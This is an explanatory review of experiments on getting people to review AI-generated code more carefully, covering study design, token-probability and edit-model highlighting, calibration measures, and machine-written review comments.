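# Experiments on getting people to review generated code more carefully

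## How experiments test the review of generated code

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before the change enters the shared code. Software teams use it to find defects, keep the code maintainable and spread knowledge of how the system works. Many changes now come from coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write and edit code over many steps with little human input. Reviewers often approve these changes after a shallow reading. Researchers have tried remedies ranging from highlighting doubtful lines to requiring an explanation before approval. The strength of their evidence depends on how they ran the experiments and what they measured.

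*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) traces code review back to the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, in which a small team with fixed roles met to examine code using a written checklist. Fagan reported that inspections could catch most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. Open-source projects later replaced the meeting with discussion on mailing lists, and GitHub, a code-hosting site launched in 2008, popularised the pull request, the lighter procedure that most teams follow today.

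### How a person reviews a pull request

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase. The author, human or agent, submits it with a title and a description. The hosting platform shows the lines added and removed, called a diff, and usually runs the project's automated tests. Reviewers read the diff, comment on particular lines and wait for revisions. They then approve the change for merging into the main code or reject it. An agent that wrote the change may also have written the description and the tests, in which case they don't give reviewers an independent check on the code.

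Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, observed ten experienced reviewers thinking aloud as they reviewed 25 real pull requests. In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer first gathered context from the description and linked discussions, then inspected the code, then decided. They mostly read changes of up to about 176 lines from top to bottom. They broke larger changes into chunks or sorted them by difficulty. Some reviewed the easy files first, while others started at the core of the change and followed the data from there. In four reviews they also ran the code or checked its behaviour by hand. Throughout, they compared the change with the solution they had expected to see.

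Shallow checking, which here means approving a change without having formed a judgment of what the code does, leaves that comparison out. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues saw something close to it even among their experts, who sometimes reached only a superficial understanding and relied on outside signals such as passing tests. "If the PR is really really big, I trust in the CI," one explained, referring to the continuous integration system that runs the tests. Shallow checking can be a sensible use of time for a one-line change, but it is much less sensible for a large change whose tests miss the faulty case.

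The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that a programmer who makes a non-trivial change by hand has to understand the surrounding code, or the attempt fails. A reviewer who approves an agent's change that already passes its tests faces no such check, and can wrongly believe they understood it.

The volume of generated code also makes careful review harder. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Among the few hundred who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 47% said they now more often fail to review as thoroughly as they want to, while 19% said this happens less often. Changes too large to review well had become more common for 60% and less common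 for 13%. Elsewhere, people have partly stopped taking part in review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) analyzed repositories where both humans and agents write pull requests. Among pull requests that got any review, humans alone reviewed 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. For 58% of the reviewed agent-written pull requests, the only reviewers were other agents.

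### Three tasks that the literature mixes

Studies of how people check generated code use quite different tasks. In some, participants repair the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), for example, they had to validate and fix buggy code from GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. People asked to repair code have good reason to suspect a fault, and they can keep editing until the program works.

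Other studies look at programmers who judge a suggestion for use in their own program. These people know what they wanted and will have to work with the result. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) is a comparatively careful experiment of this kind, because the researchers measured adoption from the code that participants submitted instead of asking whether they would use the suggestion. This measure still doesn't show whether participants were right to adopt it. Programmers can also be careless when checking code for their own use. In the survey in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of the 116 respondents said that they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it.

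Reviewing another author's pull request is harder in both respects. The reviewer did not write the prompt, has to work out the intent from the description, and usually has no more reason to suspect this change than earlier ones. It may also be unclear who is responsible for the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause review of AI-authored pull requests for 29% of them, about twice the share for human-authored ones. An aid that works in a repair task may well help a pull request reviewer too, but there is little reason to expect the effect to be the same size.

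### Seeded defects and random assignment

Records of real pull requests cannot show how well people review, because nobody knows how many defects the changes contained. Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code (cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026). The extra rounds could mean that reviewers caught more defects, that the code needed more fixing, or that the agents misread the comments.

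Experimenters seed defects by putting faults into working code and keeping a list of them. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, an experiment on machine-written reviews with a typical set-up, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) put 48 issues into twelve Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. They left out very obvious faults, such as those that crash the program, because an author would rarely submit such code for review. One of their bugs made a number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal, which needs base 16. Most of the issues were milder, such as duplicated code or documentation that no longer matched the code; only 22% of the Java issues and 36% of the Python ones were functional defects. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of what the experimenters seeded, because finding half of the outdated comments is worth less than finding half of the wrong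 calculations.

The experimenters then assign reviewers to conditions at random. One condition, the control, is ordinary review, and another adds the intervention. The assignment has to be random because developers who volunteer for a checklist, for example, may already be more careful.

Experiments can assign each reviewer to one condition (a between-subjects design) or to all of them, on different code (a within-subjects design). A within-subjects design largely cancels out differences in skill between reviewers, but one condition can affect how people behave in the next. For example, a reviewer who has just used a checklist may go on applying it from memory in the control condition and so hide its effect. Rotating the order of conditions spreads these carry-over effects evenly but doesn't remove them. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32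 practitioners each review four Python files in one of eight orders, so that the same pieces of code carried an "AI-generated" label for some participants and none for others. Participants may also drop out before completing every condition. Tufano and colleagues planned three reviews per developer, one in each condition, but only 18 of the 29 developers in their analysis finished all three.

Participants in either design also know that they are being watched. One of the ten experts whom Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed reported being highly aware of it, and possibly more thorough than usual. Unfamiliar code has the opposite effect, lowering detection rates, so laboratory results are a poor guide to absolute rates at work and more reliable for differences between conditions.

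### What to count

The detection rate is the share of known defects that a reviewer reports. A reviewer who flags everything would score high, so a study should also count false alarms, which are reports of defects that don't exist. Counting them takes judgment, because reviewers also find real defects that nobody planted. Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to grade the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The developers' grades differed by two points on only 5% of the issues, but their overall agreement was modest, at 0.315 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

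In some experiments, reviewers only decide whether to accept each change. These experiments measure overreliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting or redoing output that is right. Measuring both requires including sound changes as well as faulty ones. Suppose a warning cuts approval of faulty changes from 50% to 30%, and approval of sound changes from 90% to 70%. Overreliance has fallen by 20 points, but only because the reviewers have become stricter, not because they have become better at telling good code from bad.

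Many studies report something that is easier to collect. Review time is one such measure, and a necessary one for working out costs, but a reviewer can save time by missing things, and a longer review may include a phone call. (Tufano and colleagues had to throw out 13 of their 72 time measurements as plain errors.)

Gaze looks more promising. Eye trackers record fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. Researchers commonly interpret long fixations as signs of processing and short saccades as signs of close inspection. Chandrika and colleagues, whom Khojah and colleagues cite, found that time spent fixating on buggy code correlated with the number of bugs found. But in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), the more effective programmers made shorter fixations and skipped more of the code. A long look can mean care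 or confusion, and researchers can distinguish the two only by counting the defects found. Khojah and colleagues put faults into their files but deliberately did not score whether anyone found them.

Comprehension scores come closer to measuring how well someone reviews code, since it is hard to judge code without understanding it. Three of the nine earlier review experiments that Tufano and colleagues list used a comprehension questionnaire as their main measure. But a reviewer could correctly answer every question about the purpose and structure of the number converter and still miss that it uses the wrong base.

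Confidence is a poor measure of how well people review code. In an experiment with 47 participants by Perry and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Spinellis connects such errors to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand objects such as sewing machines and can openers far better than their attempts to explain them show. Preference has the same weakness. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of those who answered the question said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but nobody had counted the defects they found or missed.

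### Extra defects per added hour

Most interventions cost time, and a team could spend that time on something else. A simple measure allows comparison:

extra defects per added hour = (defects found with the intervention − defects found without it) ÷ (hours spent with it − hours spent without it)

All four quantities are averages per review. In a hypothetical review with four seeded defects, reviewers normally find two in 40 minutes. If an intervention raises detection from 50% to 65%, they find 0.6 more defects. If it also adds 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, they find three extra defects per added hour.

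A second reviewer is a natural benchmark. Someone equally skilled who worked independently would find about half of the two remaining defects, which is one extra defect for 40 minutes, or 1.5 per added hour. Real second reviewers probably do worse, because people tend to miss the same difficult defects. The ratio of extra defects to added time becomes unstable when the added time is close to zero, and it has no useful meaning when an intervention saves time. In that case, a study has to report the change in defects found and the change in time separately. The ratio also leaves out false alarms, which take up the author's time as well as the reviewer's.

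### How many reviews a study needs

Suppose each review contains one seeded defect, which the reviewer either finds or misses. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two such proportions, p₁ and p₂. Two conventions go into it. A 5% significance level accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference where none exists. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of reviews in each group is then

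n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a rise in detection from 50% to 65%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.2275 = 0.4775 and the squared difference is 0.0225. Multiplying their ratio by 7.85 gives about 167 reviews per group, or 334 in all. Detecting a rise from 50% to 85% takes only about 24 per group, so a study of that size can reliably detect only a rise to about 85% or more. Even this slightly overstates the study's sensitivity, because the formula is an approximation that requires at least five expected misses in each group, and the better group would have fewer than four. Such a study would miss a true rise from 50% to 65% about four times out of five.

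Tufano and colleagues had 24 reviews per condition, and they acknowledge that their study may be too small. Each program contained several seeded issues, which helps, but less than the number of issues suggests, because a tired reviewer misses several at once. Small studies are normal in this field. Six of the nine earlier experiments on their list collected 36 reviews or fewer in total. An earlier review of 103 papers by Dybå and colleagues, quoted in *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (2017), found that the statistical power of software engineering experiments from 1993 to 2002 was "substantially below accepted norms".

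A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that an intervention does nothing. Suppose reviewers find the defect in 12 of 24 reviews with the intervention and in 12 of 24 without it. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 28. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that to argue an effect is too small to matter, researchers have to name in advance the smallest effect they would care about and then show that the interval lies entirely inside that limit. If the limit were ten points, this study could not support that argument, because even the narrower 90% interval that Halsey uses for the purpose extends about 24 points either way.

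## Highlighting code that is uncertain or likely to need editing

Highlighting is meant to make reviewers look most carefully where a fault is most likely. A tool colours part of the code, and reviewers otherwise work as before. Most of these tools work on tokens, which are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model produces one at a time.

One way to choose which tokens to highlight is by generation probability, the probability that the language model gave each token when producing it. Getting this number takes almost no extra computation. OpenAI's online playground had an option to display it, and a recent tool, *TokenScope* (Fard, 2026), still shows it for generated code. The alternative is an edit model, which predicts how likely a programmer is to change or delete each token. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested both methods with programmers in *Generation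 Probabilities Are Not Enough*, which remains the most direct comparison.

### Why improbable code is often correct

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far, and then picks one. If the next token names a variable that will hold word counts, the model might give "counts" a probability of 0.35, "freq" 0.25 and "tally" 0.1, and split the rest among dozens of other names. Each name is fairly improbable even though almost any of them would work. The same thing happens when the model begins one of several correct implementations of a function. In the code that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, low probabilities clustered around the beginnings of classes and loops, comparison operators such as "<=", and new variable names.

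A wrong token can be probable because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including any mistakes in it. One program in the experiment should have been in Python but used Ruby syntax. Ruby closes a block with "end", so once the model had opened a Ruby block, "end" was a likely continuation. The display of low-probability tokens therefore did not highlight "end", even though it is an error in Python.

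Logic errors can be even harder to detect from token probabilities. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, give an example in which CodeLlama, an open model for code, produced two solutions to the same task. The correct solution compares every pair of elements in a list, while the faulty one compares only adjacent elements. The two solutions had about the same average token probability, because every token in the faulty one is ordinary code and the error is that the loop omits some comparisons.

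An edit model predicts which code programmers will change, which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know than how probable the language model found each token. It should give a low score to an improbable variable name that programmers would leave alone. But the language model can't produce these scores. Someone has to record what programmers changed in similar code and build a separate model from those records.

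### Thirty programmers and three faulty programs

Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 30 employees of a large US technology company. Half had written Python for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI code-completion tool. Each worked on three short exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. In "Ugly Number", the program must check whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. In "Base 7", it must convert a number to base 7, and in "Most Common Word", it must find the most frequent word in a paragraph, ignoring a list of banned words. For each exercise, participants had ten minutes to fix one faulty solution that Codex, an OpenAI model for code, had produced in June 2022. They could run unit tests, small automatic checks of a program's output, as often as they liked.

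Each participant saw one exercise without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted and one with highlights from the edit model. The researchers randomised the order of the exercises and which display each exercise had.

To build the edit model, the researchers had earlier given the same faulty solutions to nine other programmers, so that six people repaired each one. The predicted chance of an edit was the share of those six who had changed the token. The edit model's display highlighted tokens that at least four of the six had edited, which came to 203 characters over the three exercises. The other display highlighted tokens with a generation probability below 0.694, a threshold the researchers chose to highlight nearly the same amount of code (205 characters).

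The edit model and the low-probability display highlighted quite different parts of the code. In the Base 7 problem, the edit model marked only an extra "0" that made every output wrong, while the low-probability display marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". In Most Common Word, the edit model marked two errors, and fixing them was the smallest change that made the code correct. The low-probability display marked one of these errors, along with a comment and some correct code.

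These were the average results:

| Measure | No highlights | Low generation probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

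The clearest benefit of the edit model's highlights was speed, mainly compared with the other kind of highlighting (p = 0.003). They saved participants 40 seconds per exercise compared with no highlights, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hid part of the edit model's advantage, since 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% with the edit model.

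The differences in unit tests passed were not statistically significant (p = 0.145), though they look large. If each attempt is treated as a pass or fail, the sample-size formula for two proportions gives about 280 attempts per condition to reliably detect a rise from 38.3% to 50%, and the experiment had 30. Having the same people in all three conditions helps, but hardly enough to make up for the small sample. Experience with Python made a much bigger difference than the highlights. People with less than a year of it passed 8.3% of the tests, and those with more than five years passed 51.5%.

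The share of tests passed is also a doubtful measure of how well people found faults. In Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished within ten minutes passed all the tests, whatever display they had, so the accuracy figures for those two exercises largely repeat the finding about speed.

Survival rates, the shares of tokens that participants left unchanged, better show where people directed their effort. Tokens that the edit model marked would have attracted edits anyway, so they should be compared with the same tokens in the condition without highlights. Participants left 53.5% of these tokens unchanged without highlights and 35.3% with them, so the colour itself seems to have prompted a good deal of extra editing. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 76.8% without highlights and 73.9% with them, so participants mostly ignored those highlights.

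There is no clear sign that the edit model's highlights led people to neglect the unhighlighted code. Of the unhighlighted tokens, 87.1% survived people's edits, and the overall rates imply that roughly 87% of the same tokens survived when nothing was highlighted. The survival rate for all tokens in the condition without highlights was lower, at 79.3%, because it includes the faulty tokens that people usually changed. However, people were repairing programs until tests passed, so they had to look beyond the highlights if the marked edits weren't enough.

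### What programmers wanted from highlights

After the exercises, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed the participants five alternative designs. Participants disliked a single score for the whole program because it doesn't help anyone find the error. Nearly everyone also disliked exact percentages for each token. Several liked shading in different strengths, which would let them start with the most doubtful parts of a long program. Many wanted an explanation of why a token was doubtful, and some asked for a control to set how much the tool highlights. They saw no point in suggested replacements for single tokens, which are easy to type, but thought alternatives to whole lines or blocks could be useful.

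These preferences are for a small number of meaningful highlights. People reading prose may prefer more highlighting. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), a study of factual answers from language models, participants preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be true. The study measured trust, preference and how easy participants found it to check an answer, but these measures don't show whether they caught more errors.

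Demand for highlights on agents' work is also strong. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) designed a review tool in workshops with 17 practitioners. Its features include a risk level for each line and traffic-light colours for an AI judge's verdicts. After watching an animated demonstration, 67% of 43 survey respondents agreed that the tool would help them assess whether AI-generated changes are trustworthy, though none had reviewed code with it. (The researchers had discarded another 54 responses as machine-written.) The workshop's version of line risk differs from both kinds of uncertainty described above because it rates a change as riskier if the project's developers have rarely edited that line before.

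### How far the experiment carries

The edit model in the experiment was close to an answer key, because it recorded how six people had already edited the same three programs rather than predicting edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case. They suggest that companies could train a general edit model on logs from tools such as GitHub Copilot, which already track how programmers change suggestions. Such logs would include edits made for taste, such as renamed variables, and would omit faults that programmers failed to notice. The model would therefore not highlight mistakes that most programmers miss, which are where a reviewer most needs help.

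All three programs contained errors, so the experiment can't show how highlighting affects the review of correct code. A tool that always highlights something will highlight correct lines when the code has no errors, and reviewers may waste time on them or ask for needless revisions.

An agent's pull request often arrives with its tests already passing, so the reviewer has to find what the tests miss. In this experiment, deleting the superfluous "0" in Base 7 made the unit tests pass but left an edge case wrong. Three of the nine participants with edit-model highlights submitted this incomplete repair, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights and two of the eleven without any. The groups were tiny, but there was no sign that highlighting helped. Those who made the mistake with the edit model took 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 minutes without highlights, which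 Vasconcelos and colleagues read as a possible sign of overreliance on the highlights.

Finally, Codex in 2022 made errors that a current coding agent would rarely leave in place, because the agent can run its own code. Most of the edit model's highlights were in a Python program where Codex had written Ruby syntax, which fails immediately when the program is run.

The experiment is decent evidence that accurate highlights speed up the repair of code known to be broken, but weak evidence that they help reviewers detect faults. The lack of a clear benefit from highlighting low-probability tokens probably generalizes better, because the mismatch between a token's probability and its correctness doesn't depend on the exercise. Still, 30 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

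### Scoring predictions about lines

To be useful, a model that predicts which lines will need editing has to work on code that nobody has repaired yet. Researchers can measure its accuracy on such code without reviewers by comparing its predictions with the lines that turn out to need changes.

Papers on highlighting often start with calibration. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 10% of the lines to which it gives a 10% chance of needing an edit should need one. Calibration alone doesn't make highlights useful. If 10% of all lines need edits, a model that assigns 10% to every line is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show a reviewer where to look.

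The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also takes account of whether a model tells lines apart. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of lines, pᵢ is the predicted probability that line i needs an edit, and oᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. If 10% of lines need edits, a model that always predicts 0.1 has a squared error of 0.81 on those lines and 0.01 on the rest, which averages to 0.09. In general, if p is the share of lines that need edits, a model that always predicts p scores p(1 − p), which is the reference score.

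The Brier skill score measures the improvement over it:

skill = 1 − Brier score ÷ reference score

A skill of 0 means the model is no better than the lazy model, 1 means it is perfect, and a negative value means it is worse. In the example, a skill of 0.2 means a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072, a fifth lower than the lazy model's 0.09.

Researchers usually rescale a model's raw scores before evaluating them. The common method, Platt scaling, uses examples with known outcomes to fit a two-parameter curve that converts the scores into probabilities. This can correct consistent overconfidence, but it can't add information, so if the raw scores barely distinguish faulty lines from correct ones, the rescaled predictions all end up close to the average.

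### Finding the lines that need edits

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, applied these measures to single lines. They had two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write functions for problems with hidden tests. When a function failed, two stronger models tried to repair it with the smallest possible change, and the researchers kept the smallest repair that passed every test. If neither model succeeded, they used a known correct solution where one existed. The researchers labeled the lines that the repair changed as needing an edit. These labels avoid one weakness of programmers' logs, because tests reveal faults that people would overlook, but they still miss faults that the tests don't detect.

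The researchers then compared several ways of predicting those lines:

- **Token probability** takes the lowest generation probability of any token in the line.
- **Resampling** has the model solve the problem five more times and checks how much of the line reappears in the new versions.
- **Self-rating** asks the model to state its confidence in each line.
- **Probes** are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the code. The model they read can be a different one from the model that wrote the code.

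For GPT-4o's code, Gros and Devanbu found these skill scores at the level of lines, after rescaling:

| Method | All problems | Functions from real GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Resampling | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Self-rating | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Probe on a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.05 |

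Token probability was close to useless in both columns. Before rescaling, its skill was −0.34, clearly worse than the lazy model. This is consistent with the result with programmers, for whom highlights based on token probability had no measurable benefit.

The probes did best overall but much worse on the real projects. For that test, the researchers trained them only on the other problem sets, which are mostly short, self-contained exercises, so a company that wanted to use a probe would probably need labelled faults from code like its own. Part of the gap may also arise because a method scores higher on the pooled data just by recognising which programs come from the harder problem sets. That doesn't help anyone find the faulty line within a program.

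Resampling held up best on the real projects and needs no training apart from the rescaling, but the model has to write everything several times. That takes little compute for a single function but may take a lot for an agent's change to ten files, where two runs could also differ so much in structure that comparing them line by line makes little sense.

Another difference from ordinary review is that many of GPT-4o's failed functions were thoroughly wrong. When a model managed to repair one, the repair changed 39% of its tokens on average. A reviewer of a pull request is often looking for one bad condition in code that otherwise works.

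Calibration studies from 2026 mostly concern the whole output. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 14 models fix bugs, repair security holes and make changes requested in code reviews. They compared five ways to turn token probabilities into one confidence score, and the lowest token probability in the output was the best calibrated. They had expected something like this because most tokens in a revision are trivial and one wrong token can ruin it. A reviewer could use such a score to decide which changes to distrust, but it doesn't show where in a change the problem might be.

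Rathnasuriya and Yang are more pessimistic. They tested 17 uncertainty measures on finished programs from four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a failing program got a higher risk score than a passing one, where guessing would give 50%. The best measure scored between 60% and 70%, depending on the model and the set of problems, and no measure was consistently the best. Rescaling the probabilities made them much better calibrated but no more useful for predicting which programs would fail. For CodeLlama on one set of basic exercises, it cut the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248, but the resulting skill score was only 0.001.

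They also examined the least probable tenth of the tokens in each program, which is roughly what a tool would highlight. On a set of harder tasks that use many software libraries, those tokens had an average probability of 0.60 in CodeLlama's correct programs and 0.73 in its incorrect ones. A tool with a fixed probability threshold would therefore have tended to highlight more code in the correct programs. This is an extreme case, because CodeLlama solved only 6.5% of these tasks, and with two of the other models the averages for correct and incorrect programs hardly differed.

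Asking a model for its confidence has problems too. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next were generally overconfident about the code they had written, and that calibration was worse when the task involved a whole repository instead of a single file. All of these studies used small or older models, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But Rathnasuriya and Yang show that a model can get better at writing code without its probabilities getting better at predicting its mistakes.

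### Newer tests with people

Meta has put risk highlights into its code review tool. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on the company's past changes to estimate the chance that a new change will cause an outage. When the estimated risk is high, the tool highlights the blocks of changed lines with the most attention weight. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that control how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Liu and colleagues claim only that the weights may point to useful places, not that they reveal the model's real reasons.

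Liu and colleagues checked the highlights against changes that had caused real outages, where experts had marked the responsible lines. The top two blocks made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average and covered the responsible lines 53.85% of the time, about twice what random highlighting of the same size would achieve. In nearly half of the cases, the highlights missed the cause. The researchers also report some false highlights on automatically generated code.

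The test also covered only changes that had caused outages, and at Meta only about two changes in a thousand do. The tenth of changes that the model rates riskiest includes a little over 40% of these, so if the tool flags that tenth, roughly one flagged change in a hundred will cause an outage. In the others, the highlights will mark code that doesn't cause one. Liu and colleagues did not compare reviewers with and without highlights, so we don't know whether the highlights help reviewers catch more faults.

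The controlled experiments since 2023 are all outside programming, and their results conflict. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model that was right on four and wrong on four. Participants who saw each word shaded by its generation probability agreed with the model more often than those who saw no uncertainty information, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. One possible reason is that the unshaded words looked more trustworthy next to the shaded ones.

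Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that colour-coded highlights in answers to search queries helped people notice errors and make better decisions. According to Microsoft's design guidance page *Uncertainty highlighting*, these highlights marked tokens with low generation probability. A plausible explanation for why this worked here but failed with code is that the doubtful token in a short factual answer is often the fact the user asked for, whereas in code it is often a name or the start of a loop. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

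### The fault outside the highlights

Suppose a 100-line change has 5 faulty lines, and an imperfect tool highlights 15 lines, including 4 of the faulty ones.

Precision is the share of highlighted lines that are faulty, here 4 ÷ 15, or 27%. Recall is the share of faulty lines that the tool highlights, here 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. One of the 85 plain lines is faulty, a rate of 1.2%. If the tool gave each highlighted line a 27% chance of being faulty and each plain line a 1.2% chance, its Brier skill score would be about 0.17. That is near the better results of Gros and Devanbu, so the example is realistic for a good tool.

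Reviewers who skip the unhighlighted lines will miss the fifth fault, however carefully they read the rest. Some may well skip them, since several participants told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they assumed unhighlighted code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Reviewers given a machine-written list of suspected problems also tend to stay near the places it names.

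Whether skipping does harm overall depends on how much the highlights help with the other four faults:

faults found = 4 × (chance of recognising a highlighted fault) + 1 × (chance of recognising the plain one)

If people recognise 60% of faults in ordinary review, they find 3 of the 5. If highlights raise this to 90% for the 4 faults in marked lines, reviewers who read the other lines as before find 3.6 + 0.6 = 4.2 faults. Those who skip the other lines find 3.6, which is still better than ordinary review. But reviewers can notice a marked line without understanding what is wrong with it. If highlights raise recognition only to 70%, reviewers who skip the unmarked lines find 2.8 faults, fewer than they would without the tool. They need to recognise 75% to break even. At any of these rates they read 15 lines instead of 100, so the tool would look successful in a study that measured only time.

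The fifth fault may also differ from the others in being an omission. If a change lacks a check on the user's permissions, the tool has no line to colour. Participants in the 2023 experiment noticed this limitation, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin where something may be missing, though they did not test the idea.

Rarer faults make highlights less precise. If the code improves so that only one line in 100 is faulty, but the tool still highlights 80% of faulty lines and 11 in every 95 sound ones, precision falls from 27% to about 6.5%. The tool would then highlight about 12 lines per change, nearly all of them false alarms, and reviewers may stop looking at the highlights. One participant who had the low-probability highlights called them "noise, so I completely ignored it."

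## Giving reviewers a machine-written list of suspected problems

A highlight shows reviewers where to look, but they still have to work out what might be wrong there. Each entry in a written list identifies a place in the code, describes the suspected problem and often proposes a fix. An entry can also describe something missing from the code, which a highlight can't mark.

Reviewers who get a list have to check each entry, because the fault it describes may not exist. They still have to search the code for faults the tool missed. An experiment that only counts how many entries people accept doesn't measure this search.

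### Three conditions, 72 reviews

Tufano and colleagues ran the most direct test, using their small programs with injected issues. The 29 developers averaged 11.4 years of programming experience and worked in a code editor where they could run each program and its tests.

In 24 of the 72 reviews, the reviewers had no list. In another 24, the editor already contained comments by GPT-4, which the researchers had asked for "a detailed code review" of the program. Reviewers could keep, reword or delete these comments and add their own. In the last 24, the comments described every injected issue and nothing else. To simulate a future tool that finds every issue, the researchers wrote this list themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told participants that it was machine-written.

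| Measure | No list | GPT-4 list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues on the list (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed issues that reviewers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Injected issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | about 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
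| Confidence in the review, 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The GPT-4 lists contained 42% of the injected issues on average, yet reviewers who started from them ended up with the same median as those who started without a list. The estimate of the lists' effect is imprecise. In the researchers' regression, its 95% confidence interval runs from halving the odds of finding an issue to doubling them, so a 50% chance of finding an issue without the list could become anything from 33% to 66% with it.

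The GPT-4 list made reviews longer, at 27.8 sentences on average instead of 16.3, but it mostly added minor points. Outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The injected issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments praised a method's logic and suggested that it might benefit from more explanation. But GPT-4 missed the wrong number base in the converter.

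Reviewers given the complete list reported nearly every issue, but someone who kept every comment without reading it would have done just as well. That list had no false entries, so the condition can't show whether reviewers would have noticed one. In the more informative GPT-4 condition, reviewers kept 89% of the issues on an average list, but Tufano and colleagues don't report how many of the deleted issues were real.

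Reviewers' confidence hardly differed between the conditions. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mostly on understanding the program, and that a list of faults doesn't help reviewers understand it.

### What the extra time bought

Neither list saved time. Reviews took about a quarter of an hour longer on average with either list than without one, though the differences were not statistically significant. This is partly because reviewers have to read the entries and check them against the code. Reviewers with the complete list spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote their reviews from scratch.

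The two lists differ greatly in extra defects found per added hour. The programs had four injected issues on average, so a 50% detection rate means finding two.

- **GPT-4 list:** no extra issues in 14 added minutes, or 0 per added hour.
- **Complete list:** two extra issues in 15 added minutes, or 8 per added hour.

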